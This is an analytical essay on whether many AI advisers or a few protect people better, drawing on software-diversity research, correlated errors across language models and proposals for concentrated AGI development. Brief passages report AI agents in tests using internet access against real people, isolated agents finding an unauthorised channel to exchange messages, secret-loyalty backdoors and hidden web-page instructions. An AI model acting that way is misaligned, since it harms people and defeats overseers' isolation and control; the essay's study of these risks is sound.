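Bruce Schneier co-wrote the 2003 warning about Windows with Geer, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) he argued that it had overstated how alike computers are. Machines with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus software and settings, which is why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought the warning had played down the cost of variety, and that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert administrators.

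Schneier also objected that a little variety doesn't help much. South American farmers grew hundreds of kinds of potato, whereas a company might manage to run two operating systems, and "two is little better than one." A network that runs both also gives an attacker two ways in. Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous and diversity important, but he thought it more important to invest in protecting the systems people already had.

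His remark about two systems fits computer networks better than it fits readers. If half the public uses each of two independent advisers, and each adviser fails 5% of the time, both fail together only 0.25% of the time, so total failure is twenty times less likely than with a single adviser. But the chance that at least half the public is wrong rises from 5% to nearly 10%. His point about settings applies only partly to readers. Users of one adviser phrase their questions differently from one another, which may protect some of them from a fragile attack but won't protect them from a kind of chart that the model always misreads.

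The most careful reply came from Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, two computer scientists at Cornell University, who argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the conventional view of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads." They had earlier run a workshop on the US Air Force's plan to install virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider reported the findings in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), which sorts attacks by whose mistake lets the attacker in. The last column of the table below extends this scheme to advisers.

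| Kind of attack | Who made the mistake | Effect of identical machines | Equivalent for an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The administrator or user who set up the machine | Protects, because experts can design one safe set-up for everybody | A school gives its adviser a bad list of trusted sources |
| Technology | The programmers who wrote the software | Makes things worse, because every machine has the same flaw | The model misreads logarithmic charts |
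| Trust | The architect who decided which machines trust each other | Gives the attacker fewer ways in than varied machines would | One adviser accepts another's verdict without checking it |

The participants believed that configuration mistakes were the main weakness at the time, so they advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical desktops. They also wanted it to move quickly to Windows Vista, whose randomized memory addresses would provide some variety against technology attacks.

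The workshop participants conceded that they had no data on how common each kind of attack was and no ready-made defence against trust attacks. They also acknowledged that closing the configuration holes would push attackers towards software flaws, where a monoculture does the most harm. Scrambling stops an attack only some of the time, and it usually turns a break-in into a crash, which doesn't help a commander who needs the computer to keep running.

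Birman and Schneider were therefore defending a monoculture with artificial variety that was easy to add, and advisers have no equally easy equivalent of scrambled memory addresses. Their analysis is a good reason to have experts set up advisers rather than leave the job to every school and small firm, but it is much less reassuring about faults in the model itself.

David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, replied differently in 2007. He accepted that diversity helps in safety-critical systems, as when a plant installs two pumps of different makes, but only if either pump can do the whole job, neither depends on the other, their designs differ deeply, and they work well together. He thought computer systems rarely met these conditions. When a Canadian tax system failed, nobody could file a return, and having a different system in Ireland would not have helped. Operating systems from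 different makers are also more alike than they appear, because their developers learn from common sources, and programmers who work separately often overlook the same cases. Parnas was mostly concerned with failures, so he didn't distinguish attacks that diversity stops from those it doesn't. He granted that competition between makers of tyres or light bulbs benefits everybody, because strict standards make the brands interchangeable.

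Advisers do better than operating systems on some of these conditions. Two neighbours can use different advisers because the advisers never have to work together. A vote also has redundancy, because a correct majority can outvote the people whose adviser failed. A reader who consults a single adviser has no such redundancy, and her neighbour's sound adviser doesn't help her unless the two of them talk. Whether the advisers differ deeply enough depends on how their developers train them, and Parnas's remark about programmers gives some reason to doubt that they do.

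Size itself has a disadvantage that none of these replies removes. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, used the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra attacks and faster infections that come with a widely used product. Faster infection matters less for advisers, but a popular adviser would certainly attract more people who want to fool it, so a large provider's defences have to improve faster than the attackers' efforts grow.

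### Learning from each attack

A large provider also sees more attacks. If somebody tricks its adviser with text hidden in a web page and one user complains, the provider can block the trick for all its users. With three hundred separate advisers, the same trick might work against each one.

In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that identical copies of an ordinary program share the work of detecting attacks. Running the whole program inside a monitor that catches illegal operations would slow it down thirtyfold, so each copy monitors only a small slice. When one copy detects an attack, it alerts the others, which then monitor the same slice. Copies that have already crashed can restart with the fix in place.

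They tested this on Apache, a widely used web server. A community of 15 machines could monitor the whole program, but each machine lost 73% of its speed. With almost 16,000 machines, each monitored so little that it lost only 6%. In *Homogeneity as an Advantage*, Briesemeister, Dawson and colleagues proposed a related system that would also diagnose attacks and recover from them.

An attack harms some users before anyone raises the alarm. Suppose one user in a thousand is watching for a certain attack, and the attack reaches users in random order. On average, it will hit about a thousand users before it reaches one who is watching. That is about one in 15 users of a product with 15,000 users, but only one in a million users of a product with a billion. A larger community therefore loses a much smaller share of its users to an attack that reaches them one at a time. This advantage shrinks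 if the attack reaches everyone at about the same time.

The argument is also considerably weaker for advice than for software. The monitor in *Application Communities* detects an illegal memory operation as it happens, but a wrong verdict triggers no such alert. A large provider will therefore learn quickly about hidden instructions and scams that empty a bank account, but slowly or never about a slight slant in political advice.

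Some of the benefit doesn't require a monoculture. Rival providers can send each other reports of attacks, although each then has to repair its own model. A provider that can send a repair to everybody at once can also spread a mistake just as fast, as CrowdStrike did with a faulty update in 2024.

### Fewer companies to inspect

Regulators can get to know three companies well. Belfield expects that international rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten companies, because training the largest models takes scarce chips and huge, visible data centres. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests that, with so few companies to cover, inspectors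 could audit a model at regular intervals during its training or place supervisors on the company's staff.

Good inspectors are scarce. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and testers often share one connection that limits how many questions they can ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators see only what an ordinary user sees. It defines four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

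Government inspectors are also stretched. Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can't compel a company to hand over a model. It also had to pause its riskiest hacking tests in 2026 after AI agents in one test used their internet access to act against real people (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American equivalent is "tiny", has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If these few people had to inspect three hundred providers, they could do little more than read the companies' own documents.

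Three hundred advisers might run on only three base models, so inspectors could check much of what the advisers share by examining those three. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because software, hardware and management also cause failures. For example, inspecting the base model would not reveal the school's bad list of sources.

Having only a few providers can also compromise the auditors who inspect them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose fraudulent accounts got past their auditors, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. An auditing firm that divides its work equally among three providers gets a third of its income from each, so it has a strong reason not to offend any of them. With three hundred clients, it could afford to lose any one. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure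 of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a public body that audits the auditors. These measures matter more when there are fewer providers.

### Common ground and rival advisers

A few large providers would give people a common reading of the evidence to start from, even if they were no more accurate than many small ones. If every group instead picks an AI adviser that suits it, neighbours who argue about a flood barrier may no longer agree even on what a study of it measured.

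Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, wrote a short piece of speculative fiction about how such a split might develop, *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025). It is set in 2028, when developers have broadly solved alignment, so the trouble comes from what people want. Supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement typically use DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle often use DR-INTELLECT. A few academics and hedge funds use DR-BAYSIAN, which is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Evaluations show that it is the most accurate, but hardly anyone cares, and DR-MAGA has become very good at making its users distrust DR-BAYSIAN.

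People then start to bet through their advisers. A user gives DR-MAGA money to bet against DR-BAYSIAN. At first DR-BAYSIAN wins most of the time, but its lead shrinks, partly because all the advisers come to agree about precise facts in the near future, which is good. But the losing advisers also develop worldviews in which the bets are invalid or unimportant, or which nobody can easily test. Their users grow more attached to them.

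Some advisers foresee this and compete for people who have not yet committed, because money spent on them has more effect than money spent on firm believers. Eventually most people, especially those with significant resources, each rely permanently on a single adviser. This is trust lock-in, a state in which people keep trusting an undeserving adviser because that adviser shapes what they trust. When much more powerful AI arrives, each group hands its resources to its adviser, and the advisers trade with each other over what to do with the future.

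Several of these steps happen only if people choose their adviser out of loyalty. If users wanted the most accurate adviser, they would choose DR-BAYSIAN after the early evaluations, or a friendlier product of the same quality. More of them would switch after lost bets, unless they accepted their adviser's excuses. Competition for uncommitted users also leads to lock-in only if persuasion works better on them than a good record does. Agreement on near-term facts doesn't require loyalty, and it is the only step in which competition clearly improves what people believe.

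Competition would probably improve advice on some questions and worsen it on others. People bear the consequences of their own mistakes about a mortgage or a medicine, so a provider that gives bad advice on these will lose customers. A voter who is wrong about a flood barrier changes the result only if the vote is very close, and she may enjoy hearing that she was right. Providers can therefore win customers by agreeing with them on such questions. A user who trusts a bad adviser may well ask it to screen her conversations with other advisers, for the same reason that a careful person would ask a good one. This weakens the optimistic argument that nobody can keep users away from honest advisers for ever, and that a single long conversation with one might be enough to change their minds.

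Gooen leaves open how much advantage honest systems will have in convincing people. He also asks how unpopular an accurate system could be, and where beliefs end and values begin. The last question matters for the common-ground argument. If the neighbours disagree because one fears floods and the other fears taxes, a shared adviser can settle only what the study measured.

The sketch supports having few providers less strongly than it first appears to. "DR" stands for DeepReasoning, and the story would work just as well if a single company sold every version. A large provider has a strong incentive to offer each group an adviser in its preferred style, and may let the style affect the conclusions. Common ground depends on whether providers adapt their verdicts to the customer. Three companies could do this as easily as three hundred, although a regulator would find it easier to forbid the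 practice if there were only three.

### The case for a monopoly on advanced AI

The most detailed recent proposal for concentrating AI is about development, not advice. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill tentatively supports a project run by a group of democratic countries with at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Without rivals close behind, the project could slow down for a few months at a dangerous moment, develop the less dangerous uses first, and protect its model weights more easily. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives a related reason, suggesting that companies that now compete could better balance development and safety research in one project.

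MacAskill tries to limit what the owner of such a monopoly could do. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough for everyday decisions. Releasing the model weights, or changing the basic aims that developers give the models, would take a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

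He has substantial doubts, because the arrangement would be highly unusual, its bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions, and it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a world government in all but name. Forethought's 2024 comparison of one project with several had reached the opposite conclusion to his, also tentatively, judging centralisation "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power.

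The proposed monopoly would also exclude most AI advisers. MacAskill would limit it to large training runs aimed at AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or help create something like an engineered pathogen. He wants governments to subsidise AI for forecasting, policy analysis and ethical deliberation, which companies could build outside the project. Somebody could therefore support a monopoly on AGI and still want many different advisers. MacAskill acknowledges that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things. If regulators responded by restricting every strong base model, the monopoly would cover advisers too.

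### A single owner and nothing to compare

Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but thinks people have been too quick to conclude that this danger calls for central control. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) warns that a handful of private companies could end up deciding who can work on the most advanced systems. People would also ask a dominant AI adviser whether to trust its owner, which would give the owner further power.

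Abuse would also be harder to discover. Forethought thinks a single project could more easily give its AI a secret loyalty because fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose it. A secret loyalty is a kind of backdoor that makes the system serve one person or group. And if everyone gets the same verdict, they have no second opinion to compare it with when it may be wrong.

Defenders of concentration can propose rules, such as a charter that forbids the owner to lobby politicians or invest in the media and requires it to let other companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought doubted that such limits would hold, because a project with no rivals could abandon them without losing any business. A stricter version would confine one organisation to training the base model and leave every product built on it to other companies. That would reduce the owner's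 power over users, but any fault in the base model could still affect everybody.

A better reply is to stop at three or four providers. Each would be large enough to pay for serious testing and security, and each would have rivals with the expertise to examine its models and a commercial reason to publicise what they found. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed the safety of each other's systems. A provider could also train a second model separately, keep it private, and run it on a sample of questions to see where it disagrees with the first. This would allow a comparison without dividing users between models, but the provider would still decide whether to disclose the disagreements.

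## The case for different kinds of check

A third group thinks the number of advisers matters less than how they work. Five brands of AI adviser may have been trained on the same web pages and may search the same index for evidence, so a fault in these shared sources can mislead the users of all five. On this view, people need checks that fail for different reasons. The woman with the flood article could ask a second adviser, but she might learn more by reading the study's own table of results, looking up how accurate the author's earlier flood forecasts were, or phoning a hydrologist. If opponents sued to stop the barrier, a court would make both sides produce their evidence. Even a simple program that adds up the article's figures by fixed rules could help, because persuasive wording wouldn't affect its results.

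Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen reached a similar conclusion about companies in a November 2026 report on weaknesses that seemingly independent AI systems share. According to the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), the resulting failures could spread across entire industries. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) attributes this risk to the infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions that separate providers often share. Insurers care because losses can spread even among clients who use different providers, as Rosanes reports in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (2026).

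A customer can sometimes discover a common supplier by asking each provider for a list of subcontractors, but similar training is harder to detect. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that similar data and decision rules can make different systems fail in comparable ways, so two advisers with no common supplier might still misread the same chart.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

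Engineers faced this problem long before AI advisers. An aircraft may carry instruments that estimate its speed or altitude from different physical principles, so that one kind of fault doesn't disable them all. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed a related method for software, called N-version programming. N teams independently write the same program, all the versions run on each input, and the majority output is used. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cost was a major obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people are experimenting with many versions again.

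The method helps most if the programs fail independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on only one in a million. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a large test of this independence assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student had to write a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Every finished program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and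 compared the 241 results that each program produced per case with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, we would expect about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

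Programs from the two universities also failed together, so a shared teacher or textbook at one university does not explain this. Some programmers misunderstood the mathematics. Four compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

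Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, also caused joint failures because the same inputs exposed them. They were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students, who had blamed the experiment's result on classroom programmers and a casual process. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than the critics' own, in the experiments for which the critics had published failure rates. A group led by a NASA researcher had also found dependent failures in 20 programs from another experiment, which were written by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

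Voting still helped a great deal. The average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while majority votes among three programs failed about 40 times on average. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed about once. Results also varied a good deal around these averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the three-program teams were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

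### Why separate work leads to the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why separate development isn't enough. They imagined the whole population of programs that people might write for a given task and assumed that each version is a random draw from it. No real project could keep its teams more separate than that. Each input then has a difficulty, which is the share of the population that would fail on it. For one particular input, two randomly drawn programs both fail with a probability equal to the difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

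Chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the value we would expect under independence. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard.

The same formula applies to advisers. Suppose that 90% of misleading articles are easy, and each would fool 1% of the advisers that companies might build. The other 10% contain a logarithmic chart, and each would fool 41%. An average adviser then fails on 5% of articles. If two advisers' failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of articles, but in this example both fail on 1.69%, nearly seven times as often. Littlewood and colleagues explain that one failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes a second failure more likely. Here, if one adviser fails, the chance that the other also fails rises from 5% to 34%.

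Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method has its own set of difficulties:

Chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

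A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose the second check ignores charts and instead traces every number to published data. Logarithmic charts give it no special trouble, but a separate 10% of articles use data that nobody has published. It fails on 41% of those and 1% of all others. Like the first check, it is wrong 5% of the time overall, but the two fail together on only 0.09% of articles. This is better than independent checks would do, because each check rarely fails on the articles where the other often does. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended this result to hardware.

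It is much harder to show that a real pair of methods has this property. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in practice, and thought it might be little more than a mathematical curiosity. They concluded more modestly that different methods probably overlap less than separate uses of one method, which helps if the methods are equally good.

A different kind of check may be less useful than a second AI adviser if it makes many more errors. Suppose the second check is a human reviewer who misses 40% of misleading articles of every kind, with or without charts. She and the adviser would both miss 2% of misleading articles, slightly more than the 1.69% missed by two AI advisers with the same weakness. She does better than a second adviser only if she misses fewer than about 34%. That is still a fairly low standard, since the adviser she replaces misses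 5%.

How people combine the verdicts also matters. The calculations above assume that one sound check is enough to stop an error, as when any reviewer can block an article. Majority votes are less predictable, and varied checks can do worse under them than copies of a single check. For example, if three kinds of article each make up 5% of the total, and each kind fools a different two of three checks, then each check is wrong 10% of the time but the majority is wrong 15% of the time. Three copies of one check would be wrong only 10% of the time. A town that wants varied checks should therefore let any one of them raise an objection, and accept more false alarms, instead of counting votes.

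### What extra brands can't remove

A simple calculation shows how joint failures limit the value of adding brands. Suppose five advisers each fail on 5% of questions, and a fifth of each adviser's failures come from a common cause, such as a false page in a search index they all use. All five then fail together on 1% of questions. On the remaining 99%, each adviser fails independently about 4.04% of the time, which brings its total failure rate to 5%.

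A majority of the five is wrong on about 1.1% of questions. This includes the 1% where a common cause makes them fail together and about 0.06% where three or more happen to fail at once. Adding more brands can reduce only the coincidental failures.

| Number of advisers | Majority wrong, independent failures | Majority wrong, a fifth of failures from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
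| 3 | 0.73% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1.01% |
| 101 | practically 0% | 1.00% |

Going from five advisers to 101 removes about a twentieth of the remaining risk. A fact-checking office that does not use the faulty index would remove half of it by catching only half of the errors that get past the majority. The third group's case rests largely on this comparison. It assumes that people listen to the office and that the common cause accounts for as much as a fifth of failures. Whether it does depends on how often current models make the same mistakes.

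Using different kinds of check also helps when an attacker needs only one breach. In the earlier example of five laboratories with different advisers, an attacker has a 23% chance of getting past at least one. If each laboratory adds a human review that independently misses 30% of what its adviser lets through, that chance falls to about 7%. If all five laboratories share one adviser, the same reviews lower the risk only from 5% to about 4%, because an attacker who gets past the adviser can try five different reviewers.

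### Training models to err in different places

Developers might also directly reduce the overlap between AI models' failures. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. Their theorems cover models that give yes-or-no answers, and the results depend on why a model fails.

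Sometimes a model fails because of chance in the training process, such as the random numbers that a computer uses to set the model's starting values. Running the training again with new random numbers may then give a model that gets the input right. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works if the training method is sufficiently "replicable", meaning that with the same random numbers it usually gives the same answer even when the training examples change. Let q be the chance that one training run gets a certain input wrong, which must be below one half. Let ρ be the chance that two datasets lead to different answers on that input when the random numbers are the same. For k models trained on one dataset:

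Chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

The bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the datasets the developer might have drawn. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the bound for five models is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, for at least 90% of datasets. A method built for consistency can produce variety because, if the examples hardly affect the answer, errors must come mostly from the random numbers, which the developer can change.

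Other failures come from missing examples, and new random numbers don't help with those. Suppose one in 10,000 training examples shows a certain deceptive trick. A dataset of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none. The developer needs about 46,000 examples to bring that chance below 1%, and about 92,000 to bring it below 0.01%. If the trick is missing, every model trained on the dataset may overlook it, even if the models are otherwise accurate. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no training method avoids this need for more data.

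A developer can also train each model on a separate share of the data, which makes their errors on any given input independent. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better choice in practice when only a few models are needed, because replicable training takes far more data. Under favourable assumptions, including error-free labels, training two models on separate halves of a fixed dataset gives a better worst-case guarantee against their failing together than training one model on all of it and using it twice.

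Few advisers are trained from scratch, however, and those built on the same base model share its flaws. Suppose a base model has a one-in-ten chance of a flaw that makes each adviser built on it fail half the time on some kind of article, and advisers without the flaw never fail. Five advisers built on separate base models would all fail together about three times in ten million. If all five shared one base model, they would all fail together about three times in a thousand, which is 10,000 times as often. Cohen and colleagues note that repeating only the final stage of training generally can't repair a blind spot in the base model. Extra training runs are therefore a cheap defence against bad luck in training, but guarding against a gap in the shared data requires new data or a check that never learned from that data.

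### Arrangements and how they fail

A second opinion from an adviser with a different base model is an easy check to add. It will catch errors that come from one company's training, but not those that come from widely used data or a common search index. Users can also undermine it by asking several advisers until one agrees with them. Rewording a question and asking the same adviser again is even easier, but unreliable. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment that tested the same idea on the 27 interceptor programs. After a failure, a slightly altered input made the program fail again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault.

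Second opinions are worth more if the reviewers can't copy each other. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that do scientific research, and several of them would also suit advisers. Reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different model families. They should record their assessments before they see anyone else's. Each record should include which model produced the assessment, so that people can later find errors that models share. An independent body should hear appeals.

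Törnberg acknowledges that such rules could go wrong. Reviewers may collude or write superficial reviews, rewarding past performance can encourage conformity, and an appeals body may share the original reviewers' biases. Keeping AI reviewers apart is also difficult in practice. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation during hacking tests, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers that uses many of these rules, and wants to compare similar groups of agents under different rules, partly by giving them papers with known errors. Until someone makes such comparisons, the benefits are mostly a hypothesis drawn from human institutions.

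Open audit trails let outsiders check how a verdict was reached. Goldhaber and Sourbut's *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* describes a system in which readers could trace any claim through its citations to the original data and see the strongest replies to it. New criticism would add to the record without erasing earlier entries. Few readers would follow the whole trail, but their AI assistants could. Goldhaber and Sourbut think the hardest part is getting people to adopt such a system. Dishonest contributors could also omit sources or cite the wrong ones, and bias can return whenever somebody summarises the record. If most readers depend on an AI summary, the trail protects them only as long as someone else occasionally reads the sources.

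A town or country could also keep a reserve adviser out of ordinary use. Littlewood and colleagues describe a similar scheme for software, the "recovery block". One program runs, a test checks its output, and a different program takes over if the test finds a fault. In one experiment with professional programmers, a second version prevented about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused alone. The main advantage of a reserve adviser is that a dishonest author cannot practise on it. Somebody who tries a thousand versions of an article on the public adviser learns nothing about how the reserve would judge the most successful one.

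However, wrong verdicts trigger no alarm, so the town might never know when to switch to the reserve adviser unless its staff regularly compared the two advisers' verdicts. A provider could do the same with a private second model. The staff would have to update the reserve, or it would miss new tricks, but if they trained it on the public adviser's verdicts, it would learn the same mistakes.

The last arrangement is to keep some people in practice at judging without AI. A panel of residents might assess a few disputed claims each month, and the town could score their answers once the facts became known. This would maintain the skill and show how far to trust the panel's judgment. The panel could fail if its members consulted an AI adviser at home, or if they practised only on old kinds of deception. It also needs claims that events eventually show to be true or false, which rules out most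 moral questions.

### Slow checks and strong persuasion

An AI system can write thousands of articles in the time a hydrologist takes to read one, so human checks can't cover everything. If a town sends her only the articles on which its advisers disagree, she won't see the errors that a shared fault leads them all to make. She also needs a random sample of the articles on which they all agree, though that sample could easily miss a single article written to influence one vote.

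Some older systems cope with slow backup by stopping when their checks disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway that used two programs to control traffic around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if their results differed. A government can likewise pause a decision that can wait. That would suit most of the irreversible choices in a long reflection, if nobody else can act first. Pausing would help much less against a false story that appears two days before an election, and an opponent who wants delay could cause disagreements on purpose.

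The objection that non-AI checks are too weak is more serious. The human reviewer who misses up to a third of misleading articles helps only if she and the AI adviser miss different ones, and attackers will look for articles that both miss. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a measured reliability applies only to the mix of inputs used to measure it, and an attacker chooses a different mix. If he sends only articles with logarithmic charts, two AI advisers with that weakness both fail on 17% of them, while an adviser and the data-tracing check both fail on 0.4%. If he combines a logarithmic chart with unpublished data, the adviser and the data-tracing check may do no better than the two AI advisers.

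Very persuasive AI would create a larger overlap. A hydrologist, a judge and a panel of residents can all be swayed by arguments, as the AI adviser can. If a system can write an argument that convinces almost anybody, that argument becomes a common cause of error, and the differences in their expertise hardly matter. Checks that don't depend on judging arguments avoid this. A program that compares a quotation with its source gives the same result whatever the rest of the article contains, and a moving new essay doesn't change a forecaster's past record. From such checks, the woman by the river could learn that the study found higher water only when the gates jammed, but not how much risk her town should accept.

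For a few acts, a society could make rules that no argument can override, such as a ban on releasing a dangerous pathogen. These rules are probably the strongest non-AI protection against persuasion, and they work well for acts that almost never have a good justification. If a society applied them to the moral questions of a long reflection, they would block good arguments along with bad ones, and people would have little reason to deliberate.

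## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

If advisers share even a fifth of their errors, adding more brands soon stops helping. Nobody has measured that share for advisers as the public uses them. But researchers have compared hundreds of the underlying models on exam questions, factual claims and forecasts, and usually find the models wrong together more often than by chance. They disagree about why, and about how much it matters which company built a model.

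### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. One of their datasets held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both models got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among these at random would agree a third of the time. The real pairs agreed 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

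Agreement depended more on the models' accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. In the first dataset, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. But when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 74% of the time instead of 60%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy alone and accounts for how much probability each model gives to every option.

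Errors in the tests may explain part of the overlap. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will be counted as making the same mistake. The better the models, the larger the share of their recorded errors that arise this way, so accurate models may look more alike than they are.

Shared mistakes are a problem when one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others' answers, it scored weaker models too high because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct. An adviser that reads an AI-written article could approve the article's mistakes for the same reason.

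In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote scored lower partly because weaker models counted equally.

These percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time. That figure matters more for an adviser that only labels articles as misleading or not, because each article has only one possible wrong label, so two advisers that are both wrong will always agree.

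### Accepting the same false claim

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. The rate was 13.3% after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.25.

If two models have the same error rate p on false claims, and their errors have correlation r, the formula is:

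Chance that both accept a false claim = p² + r·p(1−p)

Gorbett and colleagues then tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, choosing the second model from another family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered a great deal, but family was a poor guide for making that choice.

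The formula shows that the case for a few excellent advisers over many different ones depends on how often the models err. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Halving their error rates reduces this to 4.2%, whereas halving the correlation reduces it only to 6.9%. If each model accepts 5% of false claims, both accept the same one 2.0% of the time. Halving the error rates then reduces this to 0.9%, and halving the correlation reduces it to 1.1%, so the two changes help about equally. As advisers become more accurate, correlation accounts for a larger share of the failures they still have in common.

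### When polling helps

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that none of five ways of combining models' answers was consistently more accurate than asking one model once. The methods included a simple majority and a vote weighted by confidence. Each combined 125 answers per question, 25 from each of five open-weight models from three families. The questions had two possible answers and covered common sense, facts, expert knowledge and future events. On future events, every method did about as well as guessing.

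When several models failed on the same mathematics problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, even though a problem can have almost any number of wrong answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would produce, by up to 0.35 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement). The models therefore share biases in how they choose answers, as well as mistakes about the subject matter. In an AI adviser, such a bias might favour one verdict when the evidence is thin.

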